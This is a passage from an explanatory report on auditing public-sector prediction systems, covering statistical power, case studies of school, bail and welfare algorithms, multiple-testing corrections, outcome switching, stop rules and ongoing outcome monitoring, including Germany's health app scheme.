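where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Here that comes to 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.000016, or about 17,300 tenants in each group.

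| Without the system | With the system | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 20% | 16% | 1,440 |

In an audit of 4,000 tenants, 2,000 in each group, the expected number of evictions would be 40 without the system and 32 with it. The audit would have only about a 16% chance of detecting that difference. If it found exactly those numbers, the plausible range would run from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.4, so the system might have prevented more than half of the evictions or caused a fifth more. An audit of this size can reliably detect a fall from 20% to 16% in a common outcome, but it has only about a 74% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in a rare one. Finding no significant difference in a rare outcome therefore usually leaves open whether the system changed it.

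Two common complications raise the numbers further. If staff act on the score only half the time, the average effect is half as large, and the audit needs about 73,000 tenants in each group to detect a fall from 2% to 1.8%. If the office randomises caseworkers instead of tenants, it has to multiply the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of tenants per caseworker and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of tenants who share one. With 100 tenants each and a correlation of only 0.01, the requirement doubles.

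### Wisconsin's dropout early-warning system

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year the system used more than 40 facts about every pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, attendance and family income, to predict the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. School counsellors mostly used the predictions to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly a decade of records, including those of about 215,000 eighth-graders with known graduation outcomes.

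The system's predictions were good, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labelled high-risk.

Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect on graduation using the cutoff for the high-risk label, a predicted graduation chance of about 75%. Among the 1,888 students very close to it, being labelled high-risk instead of moderate-risk appeared to raise on-time graduation by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label appeared to add 2.2 points over the low-risk one, and that interval also included zero. Cutoff designs can typically use only a small fraction of the data, in this case fewer than 2,000 of 215,000 students.

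The design passed the usual checks. Scores didn't bunch on one side of the cutoff, and students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. Perdomo and colleagues also say their conclusions don't depend on how wide a range of scores they include. This is true in the sense that they can't rule out a zero effect with any range they tried, but the estimate drops from 4.8 points to 2.4 when the range doubles, so the larger figure is less convincing.

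The comparison can also miss benefits that come from the system's scores rather than its labels. Schools could see both, and students just above and just below the cutoff had different labels but almost the same score. A counsellor who ignored the labels and read the scores would have treated these students alike, even if the system was helping all of them. Perdomo and colleagues therefore also tested whether the system's predictions helped forecast graduation when added to all the other data on each student. The predictions didn't help, but this test works only if they vary partly by chance from year to year, and they may not have varied enough.

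If the 4.8 points were real and applied to every high-risk student, about 340 more students in each year group of 65,000 would graduate on time. That would be well worth having, but a before-and-after comparison could easily miss it because the state's graduation rate would rise by only half a percentage point. Randomised trials elsewhere give little reason to expect more. In 2014 the US Department of Education tested early-warning systems in 73 schools and found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

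The system could also have directed help to the wrong students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before non-White students at the same risk.

Perdomo and colleagues then trained one model on all the data and a much simpler one only on facts about schools and districts. On-time graduation was 61% among the 11% of students the full model ranked most at risk, and 68% among the 11% chosen by the school-level model. They argue that help worth about 5 points per student would do as much good in either group. That assumes students in both groups would respond equally well, which nobody has tested, and the simpler model misses struggling students in successful districts. Still, the comparison shows that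 much of the system's accuracy came from identifying poor schools, which the state could have done without scoring individual children.

In October 2023, Wisconsin DPI, the state's education department, paused the system to explore tools that would better meet the needs of schools.

### Simulated gains in bail decisions

American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City cases to predict who would miss court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. In their simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed court dates.

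They coined the term **omitted payoff bias** for the obvious objection that judges may care about things the model doesn't predict. A judge who jails a man with a steady record of attending court may be worried that he will attack his wife, but a comparison based only on missed court dates would count his detention as a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes they could measure. When the model chose whom to release based on the risk of missing court, every category of crime also fell, including violent crime. They found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. These checks make the result much more credible, but they could cover only recorded outcomes. They might not show, for example, that a judge had released a defendant because a child had nobody else at home.

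The bigger limitation for an auditor is that the simulated model made every decision, whereas in almost every real court a judge sees the score and then decides.

### What happened in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score that many of them already used, and added a recommendation against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. The changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both rose. The analysis showed no change in racial disparities in detention once it allowed for regional differences in trends.

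The recommendation itself influenced judges at first. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and that adding explicit advice raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. One explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed official advice. An auditor should therefore record exactly what staff saw, since a score with advice attached can have different effects from the score alone.

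Easier bail terms can have little effect on jailing because some people would have paid the bail anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) makes a similar point about Dane County, where the judge's choice between a signed promise and cash bail doesn't determine whether someone goes free.

Judges also differed greatly in how closely they followed the scores, according to an American Constitution Society (2018) report on Kentucky and Virginia. Kentucky saw a much larger change when it took the decision away from judges and automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this program cut hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in arrests could have been due to chance. Whether the reduction in detention justifies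 the increase in missed court dates is a matter of values.

### The Dane County trial

The first year of Dane County's trial covered 1,891 people, too few to reveal much about rare outcomes such as violent crime. Of the 948 people whose judge saw the PSA, 60 committed a new violent offence (6.3%), compared with 49 of the other 943 (5.2%). The gap was 11 cases. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would have to exceed 2 × √109, or about 21, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 3.

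Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The court commissioners who set bail responded to the PSA. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released on a signature alone with the PSA and 58% without it. Yet 28% of all those whose commissioner saw the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

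| | Jailing | Missed court dates and new crime | Racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, simulated | Up to 41.9% lower | No increase in missed court dates | Could fall |
| Kentucky after the 2011 law | Slightly lower | Higher | No effect |
| Dane County trial | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

These results show that a simulated gain can disappear when people make the decisions. They don't show that the New York simulation was wrong about who was risky, since the places differ and the PSA is a simple index of nine factors that uses much less information.

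Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. The PSA may not have separated risky people from safe ones well enough, since people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. Or bail may hardly affect behaviour, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to post bail.

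If the PSA changed the decision for 13% of people in a group, and 5% of those people respond to bail, the group's rate of new crime would change by 0.13 × 0.05, or about two thirds of a percentage point. Detecting a fall that small from a rate of 28% would take more than 70,000 people on each side of the comparison. Griffin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that the PSA "simply had no effect", but any benefit was probably much smaller than the county had hoped.

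People with high scores got stricter bail, which might have lowered their rate of missed court dates and made an accurate score look inaccurate. But if stricter bail changes the behaviour of only one person in twenty, it can't have made the scores look much less accurate than they were, so the scores were probably weak predictors.

### Was the model or the program at fault?

An operator can explain a null result by saying that the model was sound but nobody used it, or that staff had nothing to offer the people it identified. Such explanations are often true. In one large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment program for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that Wisconsin's schools lacked the guidance and money to turn a warning into effective help.

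The reply is a good reason to investigate further before discarding a model. It doesn't justify the system as deployed, because the public paid for a system that changed nothing, whatever the reason. The operator also has to support the reply with evidence, since otherwise it could be used to excuse any failure.

An auditor can test it by following the score from the screen to the person and finding where the effect stops.

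| What the auditor finds | Most likely problem |
|---|---|
| Staff rarely opened the scores | Nobody used the advice |
| Staff saw the scores but decided as before | They distrusted the advice or already knew what it told them |
| Decisions changed, but people got no extra help | Too few services |
| People got the help and did no better | The help doesn't work |
| The help works, but mainly for people with low scores | The model picks the wrong people |

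Access logs and decision records are enough for the first two rows, and service records are enough for the third. The last two need an experiment. The housing office could offer a debt adviser to randomly chosen tenants across the whole range of scores, then compare eviction rates between tenants who were and weren't offered advice, separately for high and low scores. If advice prevents evictions among tenants with high scores, the model and the service both work, and the office should find out why so few tenants were getting advice. If it prevents more evictions among tenants with low scores, training caseworkers to follow the model would make things worse.

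In Wisconsin, about two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, and the main estimate excluded the rest, so unopened scores can't be the whole explanation. A log-in doesn't show whether a counsellor then did anything for a student. The state would need records of who received tutoring or counselling to tell whether there was too little help or the help didn't work.

In Dane County's trial, by contrast, the commissioners saw the PSA and changed their decisions, so more training or stronger encouragement to follow it would probably achieve little. If missed court dates are the main concern, the county could instead test help such as text reminders or free transport. It could first offer this help to randomly chosen defendants, whatever their score, and only then ask whether a better score would direct it to the right people.

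## Judging mixed results and deciding what follows

An audit that measures several outcomes will usually find that a system does well on some and badly on others. The operator can then object that any system fails on something if the auditor tests enough outcomes. This is partly true. Even if the system changes nothing, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive. About half of these false positives would be apparent benefits, so each test has a 2.5% chance of showing a false harm, and the chance of at least one in 20 tests is 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). The same calculation applies to benefits in drug trials. According to the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a company that tests ten independent outcomes of a useless drug has about a 22% chance of finding that it works. The risk is lower when the outcomes are related, as rent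 arrears and evictions are.

Splitting people into groups causes the same problem. In a trial of more than 17,000 heart attack patients, aspirin cut deaths within a month from 11.8% to 9.4%. To show how unreliable results for small groups can be, the researchers divided the patients by star sign. *Current misconception 3* reports that aspirin seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo, and seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. An auditor who compares results by age, nationality and district can easily find similar differences that are due to chance.

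The objection is much weaker when the effect is large and the auditor has measured it in many people. If chance alone would produce a result this extreme in only 1 of 10,000 tests, an auditor who tries 20 outcomes still has only about a 1 in 500 chance of finding such a result by luck.

### Choosing what will count

The simplest remedy is to test fewer outcomes. Before seeing any results, the auditor picks one or two primary outcomes, which will determine the verdict, and a short list of secondary ones. The auditor publishes both sets in a protocol and later reports the findings for every outcome, including null results.

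If any of several outcomes could count against the system, the auditor should also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% significance threshold by that number, so with five outcomes each is tested at 1%. The stricter threshold makes real harms harder to detect, and the audit needs about 50% more cases to compensate.

Holm's method, which the FDA also lists, misses fewer real effects. The auditor calculates each outcome's *p*-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the system had no effect, and sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With four outcomes, the smallest has to be below 5% ÷ 4, the next below 5% ÷ 3, and so on. The auditor stops at the first one that is too large.

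| Outcome | *p*-value | Holm's limit | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evictions | 0.010 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Rent arrears | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Late payments | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| Complaints | 0.200 | Not tested | No |

With a Bonferroni correction, the auditor would have confirmed only the effect on evictions. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2002), guidance from the European medicines regulator, describes another option, which is to rank the outcomes in advance and test each in order at the full 5% level until one fails. Outcomes ranked below that one cannot then support a firm conclusion, so an auditor who ranked complaints first could be unable to confirm an effect on evictions.

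The regulator makes an exception for safety. When researchers run many tests to flag possible harms from a drug, it calls correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive", because a stricter threshold would hide some of those harms. The same reasoning applies to much of an auditor's work, since a false alarm about evictions only leads to another study, whereas a missed harm continues for as long as the system runs.

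It makes sense to correct for multiple comparisons only in the tests that decide the verdict, provided that the auditor treats a worrying result in any other test as a reason to look again. If an uncorrected test suggests that the system increases complaints, for example, the auditor can name complaints as the only outcome of a follow-up test on the next six months' cases. If the first result was luck, the chance of finding a significant increase again is 1 in 40.

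### Outcome switching in clinical trials

A list of outcomes fixed in advance helps only if people stick to it. **Outcome switching** means reporting different outcomes from the ones a study planned, without saying so. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

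All five journals had endorsed reporting rules that forbid this. The researchers sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials that broke the rules, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter they received.

Switches tend to favour striking results, though not every switch is an attempt to mislead. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that included eight studies of how switching affected results. Switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half the trials.

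*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials in stomach and liver medicine. The most common was a change in when the researchers measured the outcome. An audit protocol that lists only "evictions" as its outcome would allow the same change, because the auditor could later choose between six months and twelve. The protocol should specify the timing in advance, along with the groups, the comparison and the method of analysis.

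An operator trying to hide a harm could switch outcomes, as could an auditor trying to find one. Changing the plan is acceptable if the auditor discloses the change and explains why, as Goldacre and colleagues did when they added two outcomes to their own study.

It is less clear how much public plans improve research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, and that later trials did so less often. Advance registration became common over the same period, but ordinary care for heart patients also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit over it. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results in studies with a registered plan than in similar studies without one. For an audit,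 a public plan is useful mainly because outsiders can compare it with the report and see what changed.

### Setting the bar

The auditor and the operator should also agree in advance how bad a result has to be to require action. The natural comparison is with whatever the system replaced. Amsterdam had the information to make that comparison when it piloted Smart Check, its model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Pulitzer Center's copy of the investigation cited earlier, reports that the city had found its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. In the pilot, the model also wrongly flagged these groups more often.

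In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city said only that it would decide afterwards whether the new way of working was "better for Amsterdam citizens". The journalists reported that it was not. But according to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site hosted by the city, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

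The alderman in charge stopped the project because the city could not rule out unwanted discrimination "with certainty". No pilot could have met that condition. Even if the model had wrongly flagged men and women at identical rates in a sample of about 1,600 applications, the true rates could still have differed. One of the model's data scientists called the city's choice "a bit like no decision", since it went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

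The alderman's caution is defensible. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city, argued that the city had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. His argument puts the burden of proof on the new system, which seems right when the benefit is doubtful. But doubts about the model don't make the old process acceptable, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers.

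A workable standard needs a margin, meaning the largest harm that the people setting the standard will accept. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the margin was a 20% rise in interval cancers. DWP also has a margin for its Universal Credit advances model, and treats a difference between groups as too small to matter if the ratio is between 0.80 and 1.25.

But DWP's fairness assessment names no result that would have led it to restrict or withdraw the model. Several ratios fell well outside DWP's margin, and DWP still concluded that continuing to use the model was "reasonable and proportionate", while promising to retrain it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the same model "riddled with algorithmic bias", and neither side has to change its mind because they have not agreed on a threshold.

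A ratio alone can also mislead. A 25% rise in evictions means one extra per 1,000 people if the usual rate is 4 per 1,000, and 50 extra if it is 200. The protocol should therefore state the margin as a number of cases as well as a ratio, and specify what follows from each result.

| Plausible range for the extra harm | What follows |
|---|---|
| All below the margin | Continue |
| Partly above it | Continue for a fixed time while collecting more evidence |
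| All above it | Repair, restrict or withdraw |

Repair is appropriate when the fault is known and the operator can fix it and retest the system before putting it back into use. Restricting the system's use is appropriate when the harm is confined to people the operator can identify in advance. If the harm is general, or a repair has already failed, the operator should withdraw the system.

### One system and three verdicts

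Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 applications for emergency payments in a year. It randomly assigns half to caseworkers and half to software that decides which payments to hold for checks. Each half includes 500 people who recently moved. The protocol treats them as a separate group because they often struggle to produce paperwork.

| Evictions within six months | Caseworkers | Software |
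|---|---|---|
| 9,500 settled applicants | 190 | 190 |
| 500 recent movers | 20 | 50 |

The software also saves £400,000 after its own costs. For 95% of applicants, it makes no difference to evictions. An auditor who looked only at the totals, 210 and 240, could not rule out luck. By the earlier rule of thumb, the gap of 30 would have to exceed 2 × √450, or about 42. Among recent movers, the same gap only has to exceed 2 × √70, or about 17.

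The office can assess the software's cost-effectiveness as health technology assessment (HTA) bodies assess a treatment's, by deciding what it would pay to prevent an eviction. At £10,000 each, the 30 extra evictions cost £300,000, so the software has a net benefit of £100,000 and the office keeps it. The result depends heavily on that price, and above about £13,300 per eviction the software does more harm than good.

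The protocol allows at most 2 extra evictions per 100 people in any named group. Recent movers had 6, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9. The whole range is above the limit, so the office can't keep using the software for everyone.

Suppose most members of a panel of people who have applied for emergency payments want the software withdrawn. They object to a computer choosing whom to suspect, whatever the eviction figures are. The advisory council that opposed Smart Check also thought it disproportionate, because only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent. A right of appeal might not change the panel members' minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

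Some of the disagreement disappears if the office considers exempting recent movers. Say £40,000 of the savings came from checking them.

| | Use for everyone | Exempt recent movers | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved | £400,000 | £360,000 | £0 |
| Extra evictions | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Net value at £10,000 an eviction | £100,000 | £360,000 | £0 |
| Within the limit on harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Panel's verdict | Against | Against | For |

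The exemption is now also the better choice on cost-effectiveness, since £40,000 is a low price for preventing 30 evictions. Only the panel still disagrees. If the office could not tell in advance who would be harmed, it would have to choose between the outer columns. Keeping the software would then be the more cost-effective choice, but it would breach the limit and the panel would reject it.

Each test has a weakness. Under the sum, any amount of harm to recent movers would be acceptable if the savings were large enough. The limit protects only the groups that somebody thought to name, and it would rule out the software even if the software also prevented 100 evictions among settled applicants. The panel can object to a harm that nobody has measured, but it leaves out the people who would benefit if the office spent the savings elsewhere, and a different panel might vote differently.

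I think it is best for the panel to help set both the limit and the weight given to each eviction before the audit begins. The office would then rule out every option that breaks the limit and use the sum to choose among the rest. If the panel still objects, the office should have to answer the objection in public.

### Continuing on conditions

When the evidence supports neither keeping a system nor withdrawing it, an operator can follow the practice in health technology assessment (HTA) of paying for a treatment on condition that somebody collects the missing evidence. *Coverage with evidence development for medical devices in Europe* suggests that medical devices are candidates for this approach because regulators usually require less evidence for them than for medicines. Much public-sector software goes into use with even less evidence.

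The evidence often arrives late or not at all. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, made 27 such decisions between 2005 and 2022 (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022, *Coverage With Evidence Development*). In four cases, it judged the evidence adequate and dropped the requirement after 4 to 12 years. In two others, it withdrew national coverage and left the decision to regional contractors. The remaining 21 were still open.

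Four of the 27 treatments never had an approved study or registry. One was home oxygen for cluster headaches, which Medicare agreed in 2011 to cover only for patients in a study. Nobody set one up, so for ten years patients could not get the treatment through Medicare.

Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025), in *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, counted 116 approved studies. By July 2023, 28% were complete and 49% had reported some results. Some of the others were recent and so understandably unfinished, but 30 had stopped early or had an unknown status. Of the 32 completed studies, 11 had not led to a research article.

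The evidence may also come from unrepresentative places. USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare’s Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* reports that rural patients made up 16% of discharges at hospitals that took part in Medicare's registries and 25% at other hospitals. A city that lets its best-staffed offices volunteer to collect evidence could likewise learn little about its other offices.

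The Dutch have tried to prevent some of these problems. Since 2019, their program has required everyone involved to sign an exit strategy before payment starts, including a plan for ending coverage. It pays only for patients whose data it collects, and it reviews progress every year. But *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) counts only six medicines that have entered the program or are about to. Two moved to ordinary coverage after 22 months, based mostly on international data. A third lost its European licence, and the manufacturer of a fourth stopped making it. The researchers say it is too early to judge whether the data collection is useful.

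The most important condition for a decision system is that permission to use it should end on a set date unless the operator has published the named evidence. An operator who is saving money has no reason to hurry, and the people whose payments the software delays did not ask for it, whereas Medicare's patients at least wanted the treatments. Suppose the benefits office's audit had found between 1 fewer and 5 more evictions per 100 recent movers. The office could keep using the software for a year if it paid for a larger random comparison among recent movers and exempted all other recent movers. If it published nothing by the end of the year, it would have to switch the software off.

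### Outcomes nobody promised

A vendor may say that it promised to find fraud and that nobody asked it to prevent evictions. This is a fair defence against blame, but a poor reason to leave the system as it is. Doctors stop using a drug that damages the liver even if its maker made no claims about the liver. Whether the vendor should pay a penalty is a separate question that depends on what it promised and what it knew or could reasonably have foreseen.

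Often the organization that deployed the system is more responsible than the vendor. It chose which cases to score, where to put the cutoff and what happens to the people above it. If the benefits office gives flagged applicants five days to find their paperwork, that deadline, which the vendor doesn't set, may be causing the evictions. Similarly, a company that sells software to predict medical costs is less responsible than the hospital that uses it to decide who is sickest. The company is more responsible if its sales staff recommended that use, or if it learned of the problem and said nothing.

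Amsterdam could not divide the responsibility in this way, because it developed Smart Check itself. When journalists tested the model, they found it more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city replied that it had not included parenthood in its own bias analysis. It had good reason to do so, even though it had made no specific promise about parents, because an earlier scorecard used in Amsterdam had counted parenthood as a risk factor for fraud.

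The journalists' finding should also be treated with caution, because the city's plan did not name parents as a group to test. On its own, the finding is a reason to test fresh cases, but it is not conclusive. The city's spokesperson also said that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish". If that is right, some of the harm to a wrongly flagged parent comes from national law, and an auditor should send the finding to the ministry as well as to the city.

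## Keeping outcome checks running after the first audit

A system can pass an audit and start doing harm a year later, even if nobody changes the software. Rents may rise, the office may lose staff, or caseworkers may begin using the score for something new. Many operators already monitor the model, but they usually don't track what happens to the people it scores.

### What monitoring usually tracks

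Operators commonly watch five things:

- **Input drift**: whether new cases still resemble the ones the model learned from.
- **Calibration**: whether predictions come true as often as they should. Of the applications that a model gives a 20% chance of fraud, about 20% should be fraudulent.
- **Error rates**: how many flags are wrong and how many real cases the model misses.
- **Alert volume**: how many cases the system flags.
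- **Overrides**: how often staff go against the system.

These five measures are worth tracking because a sudden jump in flags, for example, can reveal a broken data feed within days. But all five can stay the same while an omitted outcome gets worse. This could happen at a benefits office whose software holds 1,000 of 10,000 emergency payments each year until someone checks them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
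|---|---|---|
| Applicants' average monthly income | £900 | £900 |
| Fraud among flagged applications, predicted and found | 20% | 20% |
| Fraud in a random sample of unflagged applications | 3% | 3% |
| Applications flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Held payments that staff released early | 50 | 50 |
| Evictions among the 800 honest applicants who were flagged | 16 | 40 |

In the second year the office lost several investigators, so honest applicants waited three weeks for their money instead of three days. The 24 extra evictions are well above the earlier rule of thumb's threshold of about 15 (2 × √56). The software works as before, so monitoring it alone would not detect the longer waits or the extra evictions.

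The office could easily have caught this problem by tracking waiting times. But if the law changed to let landlords evict tenants after one missed payment instead of two, even a three-day wait would become more dangerous, and the office would need to count evictions, not just track waiting times, to notice.

### What is known about hospitals

Published examples of monitoring how hospital AI systems affect patients are rare, though nobody seems to have counted how many systems are monitored this way. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 earlier reviews. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but they showed little agreement on which methods to use, how bad a result should be before someone acts, or what to do then. Mature evidence from systems in routine care was sparse.

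A later search by the same research group found only 18 original studies, but they give some idea of what hospitals track. El Arab and colleagues describe one team that monitored a model's accuracy alongside hospital admissions and the share of blood cultures that were positive or contaminated. Another team had consultants check the software's decisions and tracked patients who came back. Tracking returning patients is closer to an outcome check, because it can reveal illness that the software missed.

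Some of the studies also show why a single accuracy figure is not enough. In one study, the model's calibration got worse, but it still ranked patients about as well as before. This can happen if every patient's true risk doubles, because their order stays the same while all the predictions become too low.

The search left out unpublished hospital reports and vendors' documents, so hospitals may be doing more monitoring than these studies suggest. But patients and outside auditors can't learn much from unpublished monitoring.

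### A workable schedule

The benefits office could run its checks like this:

| How often | What to check |
|---|---|
| Weekly | Flags, early releases, waiting times, complaints and missing data |
| Monthly | 25 randomly chosen unflagged applications |
| Yearly | Evictions, from court records linked to applications |
| Every three years | A fresh search for outcomes nobody is measuring |

Weekly checks need a high threshold, or staff will learn to ignore the alarms. If the office tracks five signals and sets each threshold at a level that chance alone crosses 5% of the time, it will get about 13 false alarms a year (5 × 52 × 0.05). With a threshold of three standard deviations, which chance crosses about 0.27% of the time, it will get fewer than one. The office flags about 19 applications a week, so the alarm for that count would sound below 6 or above 32.

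The monthly checks add up to a standing random audit sample of 300 a year.

For its yearly check, the office needs a comparison group, because evictions might be rising everywhere. Suppose that 2% of honest flagged applicants and 1.5% of unflagged applicants were evicted in the first year, and 5% and 1.7% in the second. The gap between the groups has grown from 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, an increase of 2.8. Allowing for chance, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 4.6 points.

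The office should have put its stop rule in writing by then. If it accepts an increase of at most 2 percentage points, this result lies partly above the limit, so the office may continue only for a fixed time while it collects better evidence. It could pay a random half of flagged applicants immediately and check them afterwards. Distinguishing a 2% eviction rate from a 5% one takes about 585 honest applicants in each group, or about a year and a half of applications. If the harm is then above the limit, or the office has no result by the deadline, it stops withholding payments until checks are done and pays applicants first.

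One named person should be responsible for the outcome checks and have the power to suspend the system. That person should not work for the fraud team, whose success depends on the savings. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was easier to act on when someone was responsible for it and had a set way to respond. They saw this pattern across varied studies, but nobody had tested it in a trial.

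### What it costs and how long it takes

Suppose an office makes 300 extra fraud checks a year at £60 each, linking the court records costs £12,000 a year, and the person in charge, who earns £60,000, spends half their time on the work. The work then costs £60,000 a year, or 15% of the savings if the software saves £400,000. Paying half of flagged applicants before checking them could cost the office another £50,000 a year if 100 of them are fraudulent and take £500 each.

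The delay is a bigger problem. For people who apply in 2027, a six-month follow-up ends in June 2028. If the courts take three months to release their records and the analysis takes two more, the report arrives in November 2028, almost two years after the first applicants could have been harmed.

Reporting on each quarter's applicants separately would bring the first results forward to February 2028. But each quarter has only about 200 honest flagged applicants, so a rise from 4 evictions to 10 could be chance. It makes more sense to use waiting times and rent arrears as early warnings, and to use the yearly count of evictions to check whether they still predict evictions.

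### Germany's health apps

German doctors can prescribe health apps, and public health insurers pay for them. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, reports that patients had activated about 1.6 million prescriptions by the end of 2025, at a cost of around €400 million. Only 14 of the 74 apps listed so far had proof of benefit when they joined the scheme. Another 34 won a permanent place after a trial period, 10 were still on trial, and 16 had lost their place because they could not show a benefit.

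Since 1 February 2026, makers of permanently listed digital health apps in Germany have had to keep measuring results in everyday use. The rules, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), phase in the reports on those results over two years.

| First report due | What makers report |
|---|---|
| April 2027 | Minutes and number of uses a week, and how many users quit |
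| April 2028 | Satisfaction, and one question on whether users feel healthier than before |
| April 2029 | Scores on a scientifically validated questionnaire about the user's illness, at the start and end |

The health ministry wrote the general questions. The regulator publishes a list of suitable questionnaires about particular illnesses, and each maker reports which it will use. Makers collect the data themselves, and the regulator checks whether the figures are plausible. It publishes an app's results once the maker has reported on at least 200 users in a quarter. Makers don't have to report on patients' health for apps that qualified only by improving how care is organised.

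Since January 2026, at least 20% of a maker's payment has also had to depend on the app's performance, according to the law firm Covington (2026). GKV-Spitzenverband points out that this requirement began more than a year before the first data are due.

### Do these measures capture benefit?

Arnold, Hasse and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stellschrauben für erfolgreiche Governance-Strukturen bei DiGA* that none of the three measures is enough alone. They give the example of a migraine app that somebody needs only once a month. A patient may also stop using an app because it has worked, or dislike an app that is helping. Arnold and colleagues recommend judging use against each patient's treatment plan and having an outside body analyse the results.

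Another concern is people who don't answer. Suppose 300 of an app's 1,000 users answer the health question and 210 of them feel better. That is 70% of those who answered, but the share of all users who feel better could be as low as 21%. Makers have to report results both with and without the people who quit or didn't answer. This is a good precaution, but the ordinance has no rule for scoring a missing answer.

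Even complete answers would not show how users would have fared without the app. People often look for help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. If 60 of 100 users get better and 50 would have done so without the app, the app helped about 10. The validated questionnaires will measure the change more accurately, but they will not separate those 10 from the other 50.

Makers and insurers disagree about much of this scheme, but according to GKV-Spitzenverband, both regard the new measurement as disproportionate bureaucracy from which patients and doctors will learn nothing. The app maker GAIA rejected the planned measurement in its *Änderung der Anwendungsbegleitenden Erfolgsmessung für DiGA* (2025) and called for one based on outcomes. In its *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026), the medical technology trade association BVMed recommends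 combining several sources of data and points of view, and objects to judging apps by their cost alone.

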